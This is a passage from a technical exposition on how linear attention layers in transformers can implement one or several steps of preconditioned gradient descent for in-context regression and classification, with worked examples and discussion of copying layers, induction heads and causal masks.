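In Proposition 1, the layer computes keys and values from the context pairs only. To see why, take the same example with starting weights $W_0 = (3, 1)$. Both context predictions are 1 too high, so the gradient step moves the weights to $(2, 0.5)$, and the prediction for the query (0, 1) becomes 0.5. The query's slot in the layer holds the negative of the prediction, so it starts at −1 and ends at −0.5.

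If the query token also supplied a key and a value, its value would be $W_0 x - (-W_0 x) = 2 W_0 x$, which is 2 here, and its score with itself would be $x^\top x = 1$. The slot would receive an extra $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot 1 = 1$ and end at 0.5, so the prediction would be −0.5 instead of 0.5. In general, the extra term is $\frac{2\eta}{N}\, W_0 x\, \lVert x \rVert^2$, so the output would no longer be linear in the query or the step follow the gradient of the loss on the context.

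With $W_0 = 0$ the extra value is zero, so a single layer gives the same prediction with or without the exclusion. Von Oswald and colleagues found that this holds approximately when they initialise the attention weights to small numbers. In a deeper network the exclusion matters because the query's slot is no longer zero after the first layer.

### Which weights matter

In the construction, the two products that determine a linear attention layer are

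$$P W_V = \frac{\eta}{N}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I_y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_x & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Moving the factor $\eta/N$ from $P$ to $W_V$ doesn't change them, and neither does multiplying $W_K$ by an invertible matrix and $W_Q$ by the inverse of its transpose. (The main text of von Oswald and colleagues gives the second product as $W_K W_Q$. The derivation in their appendix has the transpose, which is correct.)

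Multiplying one product by a nonzero number $s$ and dividing the other by $s$ doesn't change the layer's output, so we can't compare a trained layer's products with the construction's entry by entry until we fix their scale. Von Oswald and colleagues do this by dividing the trained key-query product by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying the other product by that mean.

For a single layer that starts from zero, many entries of $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$ don't matter. The query's label slot is zero, so the columns of $W_K^\top W_Q$ that multiply it have no effect. The upper rows of $P W_V$ change only the input part of the token, which isn't used for the prediction.

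If a matrix $A$ replaces the block $I_x$ in the key-query product, every score becomes $x_i^\top A x$, and $A$ acts as a preconditioner. Ahn and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs and weight vectors, a layer of this kind achieves the lowest training loss possible for a single linear attention layer.

### What one step from zero can predict

With $W_0 = 0$ the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x) .$$

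This is a kind of weighted average of the labels, where each label's weight is the inner product of its input with the query. A label counts most if its input points in the direction of the query, not at all if the input is orthogonal to it, and negatively if the input points away. Von Oswald and colleagues compare the formula to kernel smoothing, an older method that averages stored labels according to how similar their inputs are to a new input. The standard form of kernel smoothing divides by the sum of the weights, but this formula doesn't, so making a context input ten times as long makes its label count ten times as much. Naim and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of linear attention, which can't filter out outliers.

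*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that gated recurrent networks also learn to predict with this formula, even though they have no attention layers. These networks read their input one token at a time and multiply signals inside the network.

To see when the prediction is right, suppose the labels have no noise and $y_i = W^* x_i$. With $S$, the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ from the first section, the formula becomes

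$$\hat y = \eta\, W^* S\, x .$$

This is correct for every rule and every query only if $\eta S = I$. The input coordinates must then be uncorrelated and have the same mean square, and $\eta$ must be the inverse of that mean square. In the example, the true weights are (2, 1) and the step from zero points along (2.5, 1.5), so no learning rate can reach them. Choosing $\eta = 2/3$ gives the right answer for the query (0, 1) but predicts 1.67 instead of 2 for (1, 0). If the second context pair were (0, 1) with label 1, the inputs would be orthogonal and of equal length, and a step with $\eta = 2$ would find (2, 1) exactly.

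More data doesn't remove the problem. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) considers the limit in which expectations replace the sums over the context. In this limit, one step from zero with $\eta = 1$ multiplies the query by the covariance between inputs and labels. In a linear model, this covariance equals the true weights times the covariance of the inputs, so the prediction is exact only if the input covariance is the identity.

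Even for inputs with that covariance, a finite context leaves a large error. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, calculated the smallest average error that one step can reach. For the regression tasks of Garg and colleagues, this error is

$$\frac{d + 1}{N + d + 1}$$

on the scale where always answering zero scores 1. For 20 input dimensions this is 0.51 with 20 context pairs and 0.34 with 40. The trained transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.02 with 20 pairs, for which a single step would need about 1,000. So whatever that transformer computes, it does much better than one step from zero.

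### Starting from a shared guess

If the weight vectors of different prompts scatter around a nonzero mean $w_0$, starting from $W_0 = w_0^\top$ is better than starting from zero, because the context then only has to supply the difference from the mean. The construction allows this, but the query's label slot must hold $-W_0 x$ instead of the usual zero. With a zero there, the layer returns $\Delta W x$ without the term $W_0 x$.

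Zhang and colleagues proved that no choice of weights for a single linear attention layer fully makes up for this. They compared such a layer with a block that adds a linear MLP (another matrix multiplication) after the attention. For inputs with identity covariance, the attention layer's lowest error is higher than the block's by at least $\frac{2}{3(N+1)} \lVert w_0 \rVert^2$. This bound shrinks as the context grows, but it can be large if the shared part is large.

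Their weights for the block use both parts of the query token. The attention layer puts $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x$ into the label slot and also changes the input part from $x$ to $x - \eta S x$. The MLP multiplies the input part by $W_0$ and adds the result to the label slot:

$$W_0\,(x - \eta S x) + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i^\top x = W_0 x + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,x_i^\top x .$$

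The right-hand side is the prediction after one gradient step from $W_0$. In the example with $W_0 = (3, 1)$, attention changes the input part from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5) and puts 1.5 into the label slot. The MLP adds $3 \cdot (-0.5) + 1 \cdot 0.5 = -1$ to the label slot, which gives 0.5, the same prediction as before.

Zhang and colleagues also trained six-layer GPT-2 models with and without their MLPs, on prompts with 20 input dimensions and 40 context pairs. When the mean weight vector was zero, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without them. When every entry of the mean was 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they have softmax attention and several layers, but the MLPs reduced the loss far more when the mean was nonzero, as one would expect from the theorem.

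### The same step for classification

Starting from zero also makes it hard to tell which loss a layer reduces. At $W_0 = 0$ the residuals equal the labels, so a step on the squared error is the same as a step on the additive loss $-y^\top W x$ of plain linear attention. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, showed that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also leads to the same formula.

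With $C$ classes, each label $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The internal model gives the class probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$. (This softmax acts on the output, and the attention is still linear.) The cross-entropy loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and its gradient is

$$\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i^\top .$$

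At $W = 0$ the model gives every class the probability $1/C$. After one step, the scores of the classes for the query are therefore

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big(y_i - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\Big)\,x_i^\top x \;=\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{NC}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N x_i^\top x\Big)\mathbf{1} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The last term adds the same number to the score of every class. Such a shift multiplies all the exponentials in the softmax by a common factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. What remains is the formula from regression:

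$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x)\Big).$$

Dragutinović and colleagues implement it with the same key-query product as in Proposition 1 and

$$P W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \frac{\eta}{N} I_y \end{pmatrix}.$$

The positive sign makes a flip at the readout unnecessary.

For example, suppose (1, 0) belongs to class A and (1, 1) to class B, the query is (0, 1), and $\eta = 1$ as before. The true gradient step gives scores of −0.25 for A and 0.25 for B, while the attention layer gives 0 and 0.5. In both cases the probability of B is 0.62.

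The shortcut works only for the first step, when the weights are zero. With any other weights, $\mathrm{softmax}(W x_i)$ generally differs from one context input to the next, so it no longer shifts all the class scores equally. The value matrix can't compute these probabilities because they are not a linear function of the token. In regression, the label slots contain the correct residuals after the first layer, but in classification, a second step would need a nonlinear operation to compute them.

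## Paired tokens, copying layers and causal masks

The one-step weights require each context token to hold both an input and its label. In the prompts of Garg and colleagues, inputs and labels are separate tokens, in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x$. If input tokens have the form $(x_i, 0)$ and label tokens the form $(0, y_i)$, the weights of Proposition 1 with $W_0 = 0$ give every input token a value of zero and every label token a key of zero. Every term of the attention sum is then zero, so the layer changes nothing.

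### Building the pairs

An earlier attention layer can bring inputs and labels together if the tokens carry positional encodings, which are vectors that mark a token's place in the sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 3. Let the code $p_j$ be a vector with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and append it to token $j$. The weights use the code as the key and a shifted code as the query vector:

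$$k_i = p_i, \qquad q_j = p_{j+1}, \qquad k_i^\top q_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each token therefore receives only the value of its right-hand neighbour. If the value is the neighbour's content, the token for $x_1$ becomes $(x_1, y_1)$, as Proposition 1 requires. In the published weights, the value also contains a term that cancels the code, so the label replaces the code in the token.

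The proposition also covers softmax attention, but the scores then need a large multiplier. Ten pairs and a query make 21 tokens, and a score of 1 for the neighbour and 0 for every other token would give the neighbour only 12% of the softmax weight. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 99.9%.

The layer also copies $x_2$ into the token for $y_1$, which creates a pair that is not part of the task. Von Oswald and colleagues consider this useful for language, where any two neighbouring tokens could be an input and its output. For regression, they suggest a second attention head that subtracts each label token from itself.

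Once the pairs exist, their order doesn't matter for regression, so *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) leaves out positional encodings. The network still has to tell the query apart from the context. Hagiwara points out that attention alone can't do this, for example when a layer has to average only the context inputs, so the network needs a mask or a positional encoding.

### Training two layers on alternating tokens

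Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a two-layer attention network on alternating tokens. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, which makes sense if one layer is used for copying. Training took about ten times longer than with ready-made pairs, and its speed varied a lot between random seeds. Shortly before the loss dropped to the level of gradient descent, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token and stayed insensitive to the others.

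They could not get this to work with linear attention in both layers and had to use softmax attention in the first. Proposition 3 shows that a linear layer can copy, so the problem was in training rather than in what the layer can express. The evidence for copying is indirect, a matching loss and a pattern of sensitivities, and they call the findings preliminary.

A follow-up gives better evidence. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained seven-layer softmax transformers to predict the next element of a sequence in which each element depends linearly on the one before. Each token held a single element. After training, a linear readout of the first layer's output at position 50 recovered element 49 almost perfectly. The first layer attended only to the current token and the one before it.

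In such sequences, each element is both the label for the one before it and the input for the one after it, so overlapping pairs are correct. But when the same network receives a regression prompt with $n$ examples, the copying layer adds $n - 1$ false pairs that match a label with the next, unrelated input. The network still learned from the examples, but less well than it could have, and its error rose briefly before it fell. Ordinary least squares on the same overlapping pairs showed the same initial rise in error, so the false pairs are a plausible cause.

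### The likeness to induction heads

The copying layer was already known from research on language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit that continues a text of the form "A B … A" with B. One attention head copies information from the previous token into each token, so the token B also records that A came before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to the token whose recorded predecessor matches the current A, and raises the probability that B comes next. The circuit occurs in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because, before the copying step, B and the second A share no information that attention could match.

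With A as the input and B as the label, the copying step is the same as before, except that the label token copies the input before it. The later layers differ in how they weight the pairs. An induction head predicts $\sum_i a_i y_i$, where the $a_i$ are the softmax weights for the scores $\beta\, x_i^\top x$, and $\beta$ is so large that the closest match gets nearly all the weight. A gradient step from zero weights uses the plain inner products $x_i^\top x$. If every word is a vector with a single 1, these products are 1 for the same word and 0 for any other, so the gradient step also returns whatever followed A earlier, up to a scale factor. When inputs can be partly similar, the methods can give different predictions, because the induction head relies on the nearest examples while gradient descent fits a linear rule.

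In the follow-up, von Oswald and colleagues tested whether their trained transformers take gradient steps or retrieve the closest match. They replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. For high-dimensional inputs, the replacement made little difference from the second layer onwards, but the first layer could not be replaced this way. This fits a copying layer followed by gradient steps and counts against retrieval, at least on linear tasks.

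### Gradient descent from elementary operations

Akyürek and colleagues work with alternating tokens from the outset. They define four operations on the columns of the network's internal state:

- **mov** copies entries from one column to the same or a later column.
- **mul** treats two blocks of entries in a column as matrices and multiplies them.
- **div** divides a block by the absolute value of another entry.
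- **aff** applies a linear map to one or two blocks and adds a constant.

Each takes one transformer layer. Nine of them in sequence perform a gradient step on a single pair $(x_1, y_1)$ and apply the result to the query $x$:

1. Copy $x_1$ into the column of $y_1$ (mov).
2. Compute the prediction $w^\top x_1$ (aff).
3. Subtract the label $y_1$ (aff).
4. Multiply the difference by $x_1$, which gives the gradient up to a factor of 2 (mul).
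5. Write the starting weights $w$ into the column (aff).
6. Include the gradient of a penalty on large weights (aff).
7. Subtract the scaled gradient from $w$ to get $w'$ (aff).
8. Copy $w'$ into the query's column (mov).
9. Compute $w'^\top x$ (mul).

Division is not needed here, but it is in their solver for ridge regression.

Attention does the copying, guided by positional encodings, and the feed-forward network does the arithmetic. Multiplication is the hard part, because a feed-forward network only adds its inputs and passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function, here the GeLU. For small numbers this function is close to a line plus a parabola, and the parabola yields a product:

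$$ab \approx \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b)\big).$$

For $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ the formula gives 0.0195 instead of 0.02. Scaling the numbers down first makes it more accurate. Linear attention doesn't need this trick because it already multiplies queries, keys and values.

A full pass over the context repeats the chain for each pair, starting each time from the weights just computed. The context in the previous section was (1, 0) with label 2 and (1, 1) with label 3. Without the penalty, and with each update adding the residual times the input, the weights go from zero to (2, 0) and then to (3, 1). One gradient step on both pairs with $\eta = 1$ gave (2.5, 1.5). So the chain runs stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, while the single layer of Proposition 1 takes a step on the whole batch.

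| | Single-layer construction | Chain of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | paired, or alternating with a copying layer in front | alternating |
| Pairs used in one step | all $N$ | one |
| Layers | 1, or 2 with the copying layer | about 9 per pair, so proportional to $N$ for a full pass |
| Width | $d + 1$, plus positional codes if the layer must copy | proportional to $d$ for one step, to $N + d$ for a full pass |
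| Type of layer | linear attention only | softmax attention and feed-forward network |
| Result | exact | approximate |

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, give eight layers with four heads each as a loose upper bound on what a single gradient descent step requires. The extra depth allows the chain of operations to run on standard transformer layers, including causally masked ones, and to be rearranged into other algorithms.

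### What a causal mask changes

Most language models learn to predict every token of a text from the tokens before it. They use a causal mask, which lets token $j$ attend only to tokens $1$ to $j$, so that the network can't see the tokens it has to predict. *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* (2024) reports that without the mask, a network with positional encodings can use later labels during training and reach almost zero training loss.

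The copying layer of Proposition 3 attends one token ahead, which a causal mask prevents, so the label token has to copy the input before it instead. A single gradient step still works under the mask because the query comes last and can attend to every pair. The mask can also help, because in the follow-up by von Oswald and colleagues, one masked layer takes a separate gradient step at every position, each on the pairs up to that point.

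The trouble starts with the next layer. Its values should be the residuals of one shared model, but the residual at position $j$ now comes from a model that has seen only the first $j$ pairs. Ding and colleagues show that a stack of such layers maintains different weights for each position:

$$W_j^{(l)} = W_j^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{j} \big(y_i - W_i^{(l-1)} x_i\big)\, x_i^\top .$$

The superscript counts layers. The residual of pair $i$ depends on $W_i$ and not on $W_j$, so the errors of early positions spread to later ones. If the step is small enough, the process settles when every residual is zero, which means $W_j x_j = y_j$ at each position. Since $W_{j+1}$ differs from $W_j$ only by a multiple of $x_{j+1}^\top$, the limit must satisfy

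$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \frac{1}{\lVert x_{j+1} \rVert^2}\,\big(y_{j+1} - W_j x_{j+1}\big)\, x_{j+1}^\top .$$

This is online gradient descent, which visits each example once, in order. It is also the delta rule with a step size that fits the newest pair exactly. With infinitely many layers, the masked stack therefore reaches the same result as a single pass through the data.

In the running example the limit is $W_1 = (2, 0)$ and $W_2 = (2.5, 0.5)$. The right answer for the query (0, 1) is 1. With $\eta = 1$, the predictions develop as follows:

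| Attention among context pairs | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 |
| Causal | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the causal case, both context residuals go to zero, even though $W_2$, which is used for the query, predicts 2.5 for the first pair instead of 2. The result also depends on the order of the examples, and swapping the pairs changes the limit for the query to 1.5.

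More examples reduce the error slowly. Without label noise, each update removes the weight error along the newest input and leaves the rest unchanged. If inputs point in random directions, each example multiplies the squared error by $1 - 1/d$ on average. With 16 dimensions and 40 examples, about 8% remains, whereas least squares is exact after 16 examples. With noisy labels, the error never converges to zero, because every update fits the newest label completely, including its noise.

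Ding and colleagues ran the constructed layers on this task, with 16 dimensions and 40 examples. With full attention among the context pairs, the error on queries kept falling from layer to layer. With the causal mask, the query error stayed above 0.1, even though the error on the context pairs kept falling. Bringing the limiting query error below 0.01 took over 100 examples, and more when the inputs had a nonzero mean.

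Full attention also did better in trained networks. In 24-layer softmax transformers, the squared error on linear regression was 0.0025 with full attention and 0.016 with the mask. Ding and colleagues also pretrained language models of three sizes in both versions. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, the largest model scored 39.5% when the prompt's tokens could all attend to each other and 30.5% with the mask. The MMLU gap fits the theory but does little to confirm it, since attention in both directions can help a model read a question in ways unrelated to gradient descent.

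The theorem also doesn't limit causal transformers in general. On the regression task, the masked stack of one-step layers would settle at an error of about 0.4, and the trained causal network did 25 times better. The causal transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained came close to least squares, so these networks must compute something other than what the masked stack does. In one candidate, from the follow-up by von Oswald and colleagues, the layers first transform the inputs, which needs no residuals, and then take a single gradient step at the end. *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2024) instead modifies the descent so that each position uses only what came before, and proves that this version converges exponentially fast.

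### Prompt length

Because the factor $\eta/N$ in the one-step weights is fixed, a layer set for $N$ pairs that receives $N'$ has an effective learning rate of $\eta N'/N$. In a deeper stack with full attention, the descent diverges once $\eta \lambda_{\max} N'/N$ exceeds 2, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$. A network set with a large learning rate can therefore fail on a prompt only two or three times as long as the ones it was built for.

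With a causal mask, the mismatch arises even inside a single prompt, because position $j$ sums over $j$ pairs and so has a learning rate of $\eta j/N$. Averaging, as softmax attention does, so that position $j$ uses $\eta/j$, keeps the step length stable for the query, but Ding and colleagues found that it makes the masked stack worse. The relevant condition number grows by a factor of about $N/2$, so the stack needs many more layers to converge. It also converges to a worse limit, because the online rule now multiplies the old weights by $j/(j+1)$ before each new pair. Even exactly correct weights shrink at every position, and a single new example can correct them only along its own input.

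## Stacked layers that run several preconditioned steps

If all context pairs can attend to each other, we can stack copies of the one-step layer, and each copy takes one more step of gradient descent on the same data. From here on, each token holds an input and its label, and the attention is linear with no causal mask.

### Why the next layer continues the descent

Let $W_\ell$ be the internal model after $\ell$ steps of gradient descent from $W_0$. We want to show that after $\ell$ layers the tokens are

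$$e_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i - (W_\ell - W_0)\,x_i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_{N+1} = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ -W_\ell\, x \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is true before the first layer, when the label slots hold the labels and the query's slot holds $-W_0 x$. Suppose it is true after $\ell$ layers. The value matrix of Proposition 1 then turns context token $i$ into

$$W_0 x_i - \big[\,y_i - (W_\ell - W_0)\,x_i\,\big] = W_\ell x_i - y_i ,$$

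which is minus the residual of the current model. The scores are still $x_i^\top x_j$, because no layer has changed the inputs. The next layer therefore adds $-(W_{\ell+1} - W_\ell)\,x_j$ to every label slot, and the statement is true after $\ell + 1$ layers as well. A single sign flip after the last layer gives the prediction.

When $W_0 = 0$, the label slots hold exactly the residuals. The next gradient depends only on the inputs and the residuals, so the stack doesn't need the original labels or $W_\ell$.

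In the example with context pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, query (0, 1) and $\eta = 1$, the layers compute:

| Layers | $W$ | Residuals | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2 and 3 | 3.25 | 0 |
| 1 | (2.5, 1.5) | −0.5 and −1 | 0.3125 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (1.75, 1) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.03125 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 1.125) | 0 and −0.125 | 0.0039 | 1.125 |

The prediction after two layers is exactly right by coincidence. The weights (1.75, 1) would still give 1.75 instead of 2 for the input (1, 0), and the third layer moves the query's prediction away from 1 again. The matrix $S$ has eigenvalues of about 1.31 and 0.19 here, so each layer multiplies the error along one eigenvector by −0.31 and along the other by 0.81. It takes 11 layers to cut the error along the second eigenvector to a tenth.

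Von Oswald and colleagues similarly took a layer trained to make a single step and applied it up to 50 times. The predictions soon diverged, as did those of ordinary gradient descent with the learning rate that was best for one step. A step size chosen for a single step only has to help on average over the prompts, so $\eta\lambda_{\max}$ can exceed 2 on some of them, and repeated steps diverge on those prompts. After they multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods reduced the loss steadily over all 50 steps.

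### A preconditioner in each layer

The slow direction in the example is a conditioning problem, and a layer can address it through its scores. Let layer $\ell$ have the weights

$$W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} A_\ell & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -\frac{1}{N} I_y \end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are now $x_i^\top A_\ell\, x_j$. The induction goes through as before, and the internal model follows

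$$W_\ell = W_{\ell-1} - \nabla L(W_{\ell-1})\,A_\ell .$$

This is Lemma 1 of Ahn and colleagues. Each layer may have a different matrix $A_\ell$, and setting $A_\ell = \eta I$ gives plain gradient descent. Their lemma starts from zero weights, while *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves the equivalence for any starting point.

The ideal preconditioner for least squares is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which here is $S$. In the example,

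$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The plain step from zero gave (2.5, 1.5). Multiplying this by $A$ gives (2, 1), the true weights, so one layer solves the problem. The query's attention scores with the two keys change from 0 and 1 to −2 and 2, and the prediction is $(2 \cdot (-2) + 3 \cdot 2)/2 = 1$.

However, $A$ is part of the trained weights, while $S$ depends on the prompt, so a fixed $A$ can at best suit the distribution of prompts. Suppose the second context pair is (0, 1) → 1 instead of (1, 1) → 3, the case that a single plain step with $\eta = 2$ solves. The layer with this $A$ arrives at (1, 0) and predicts 0 for the query. More layers with the same $A$ don't help, because in the long run each one makes the error about 1.6 times larger.

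### The best preconditioner for one layer

Theorem 1 of Ahn and colleagues gives the best compromise for a single layer. Let the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the true weight vector from a standard Gaussian. A linear attention layer then reaches its lowest possible training loss with

$$A = \Big( \frac{N+1}{N}\,\Sigma + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N}\, I \Big)^{-1},$$

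where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the input variances.

As prompts get longer, the formula approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$. In almost every long prompt, $S$ is close to $\Sigma$, so this fixed matrix is close to the ideal one for that prompt.

The term with $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is a regulariser that shrinks the step when data are scarce. Every label depends on all the input coordinates. In a short prompt, the contributions of the other coordinates don't average out, so they distort the gradient for any one weight. Dividing the gradient for a low-variance coordinate by its variance would amplify this distortion along with the signal. For five coordinates with variances 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, the inverse covariance would multiply the gradient for the last coordinate by 16, but the best layer multiplies it by only 4.3 with 20 context pairs and by 12.6 with 200.

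If $\Sigma$ is the identity, the formula reduces to plain gradient descent with

$$\eta = \frac{N}{N + d + 1} .$$

For $d = 5$ and $N = 20$ this is 20/26, or about 0.77. We can check it directly. One step from zero gives $W_1 = \eta\, W^* S$, and for standard Gaussian inputs the average of $S$ is $I$, while the average of $S^2$ is $\frac{N+d+1}{N} I$. The average squared error is therefore proportional to

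$$1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\, \frac{N + d + 1}{N},$$

which is smallest at the stated $\eta$. A full step with $\eta = 1$ would be right if $S$ were always the identity, but its random variation makes a shorter step better. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) derives the same learning rate for the best single layer.

### Several layers: global minima and critical points

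With more layers, the training loss becomes a complicated polynomial in the matrices $A_\ell$, and Ahn and colleagues can prove less about it. In the following table, $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ is the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and $B_\ell$ is a matrix that lets a layer change the inputs too.

| Theorem | Layers | Inputs | True weights | Free to vary | Result about |
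|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ | $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ | all weights | global minimum |
| 2 | two | $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ | $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ | symmetric $A_\ell$ | global minimum |
| 3 | any number | $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ | $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma^{-1})$ | $A_\ell$ | critical points |
| 4 | any number | $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ | $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma^{-1})$ | $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ | critical points |

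According to Theorem 2, some pair of diagonal matrices achieves the lowest loss for two layers. With these matrices, the network runs two steps of gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each coordinate. The theorem doesn't establish whether these rates differ, although nothing in the data distinguishes one coordinate from another.

Theorem 3 allows correlated inputs but assumes that the true weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. This describes data generated from standard Gaussian inputs and weights, where the network receives the inputs only after an unknown linear transformation. The weights are larger in directions where the inputs vary less, so each direction contributes equally to the labels, and the regulariser from Theorem 1 is no longer needed. The theorem states that among networks whose preconditioners are all multiples of the inverse input covariance, $A_\ell = a_\ell\,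 \Sigma^{-1}$, there are some for which the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating the data in their undistorted coordinates leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, so we can average any small change to the weights over all rotations. The averaged change keeps every $A_\ell$ a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and reduces the loss at least as fast as the original change. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero during descent within this family.

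A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is exactly zero. It can be a minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss still decreases in some directions. So Theorem 3 doesn't rule out better weights elsewhere, and strictly, the gradient may approach zero without reaching it. There are also several equivalent solutions. If all the $A_\ell$ are multiples of the same matrix, swapping two layers changes nothing, just as two plain gradient steps with different learning rates give the same result in either order. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry and Saunshi, 2024) gives a stronger result for looped transformers, which apply one set of weights repeatedly. For these, the global minimum itself implements several steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

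Ahn and colleagues tested Theorem 3 with three layers, five input dimensions and 20 context pairs. The inputs had the five variances from the example above, along randomly chosen axes. The researchers trained only the matrices $A_\ell$, from random starting values, and averaged over five runs. The loss fell almost to zero, and all three matrices approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The matrices came no closer to multiples of the identity, so the network had not learned plain gradient descent. The low loss suggests that these critical points may be global minima. But because the researchers fixed all the other weights to match the construction, the experiment can't show whether training those weights too would produce the same pattern.

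### When the covariance changes between prompts

All of this assumes that every prompt has the same input covariance. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes a stack of linear attention layers with and without this assumption. The layers share one matrix $A$ and leave the inputs unchanged.

They found that adding layers doesn't help when the covariance is fixed and prompts are very long, because one layer with $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ already reaches zero loss on noise-free data. More layers help with shorter prompts, and for uncorrelated inputs they help most when there are about as many context pairs as input dimensions.

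The learned preconditioner is sensitive to changes in the prompts' covariance, though. If the test prompts have covariance $\Sigma'$ instead of $\Sigma$, each layer multiplies the remaining error by $I - \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$. Along a direction whose variance has halved, each layer halves the error, so extra layers slowly make up for the mismatch. If the variance has tripled, the factor is −2, and each extra layer doubles the error.

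Bordelon and colleagues then gave every prompt its own covariance by rotating the inputs at random. No fixed matrix suits all of these prompts, so training leads to $A = \gamma I$, which is plain gradient descent. This works for any orientation of the data but converges slowly when the data are badly conditioned, so adding layers helps however long the prompt is. If the eigenvalues of the covariance follow a power law, the remaining loss also falls as a power of the number of layers.

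### GD++: transforming the inputs as well

The stacks so far never change the inputs, so their preconditioners can't depend on the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained networks had got around this. When they trained linear attention networks with several layers, the networks did better than the same number of gradient steps, even with a tuned learning rate. The reason was a block of $P W_V$ that Proposition 1 sets to zero:

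$$P W_V = \begin{pmatrix} -\gamma I_x & 0 \\ 0 & -\frac{\eta}{N} I_y \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower block takes the usual gradient step on the labels. The upper block changes the inputs. If $X$ is the matrix with the context inputs as columns, the sum of value times score is now

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^N x_i\,(x_i^\top x_j) = (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j .$$

Von Oswald and colleagues call this variant GD++. A single attention head transforms the inputs and takes the gradient step in the same layer. The query's input goes through the same transformation as the context inputs, so attention scores between them remain meaningful in later layers.

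Let $M = I - \gamma XX^\top$. The second layer computes the scores $(M x_i)^\top (M x_j) = x_i^\top M^2 x_j$. With these scores, it takes a gradient step on the original inputs with the preconditioner $\eta M^2$, where $M$ is computed from the inputs in the prompt. Transforming the inputs doesn't improve the first layer's step, because that layer calculates its gradient before the inputs change. The last layer's transformation is useless because no gradient step follows it.

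To see why the transformation helps, let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, which is $N$ times the corresponding eigenvalue of $S$. The transformed inputs have the matrix $M XX^\top M$, so

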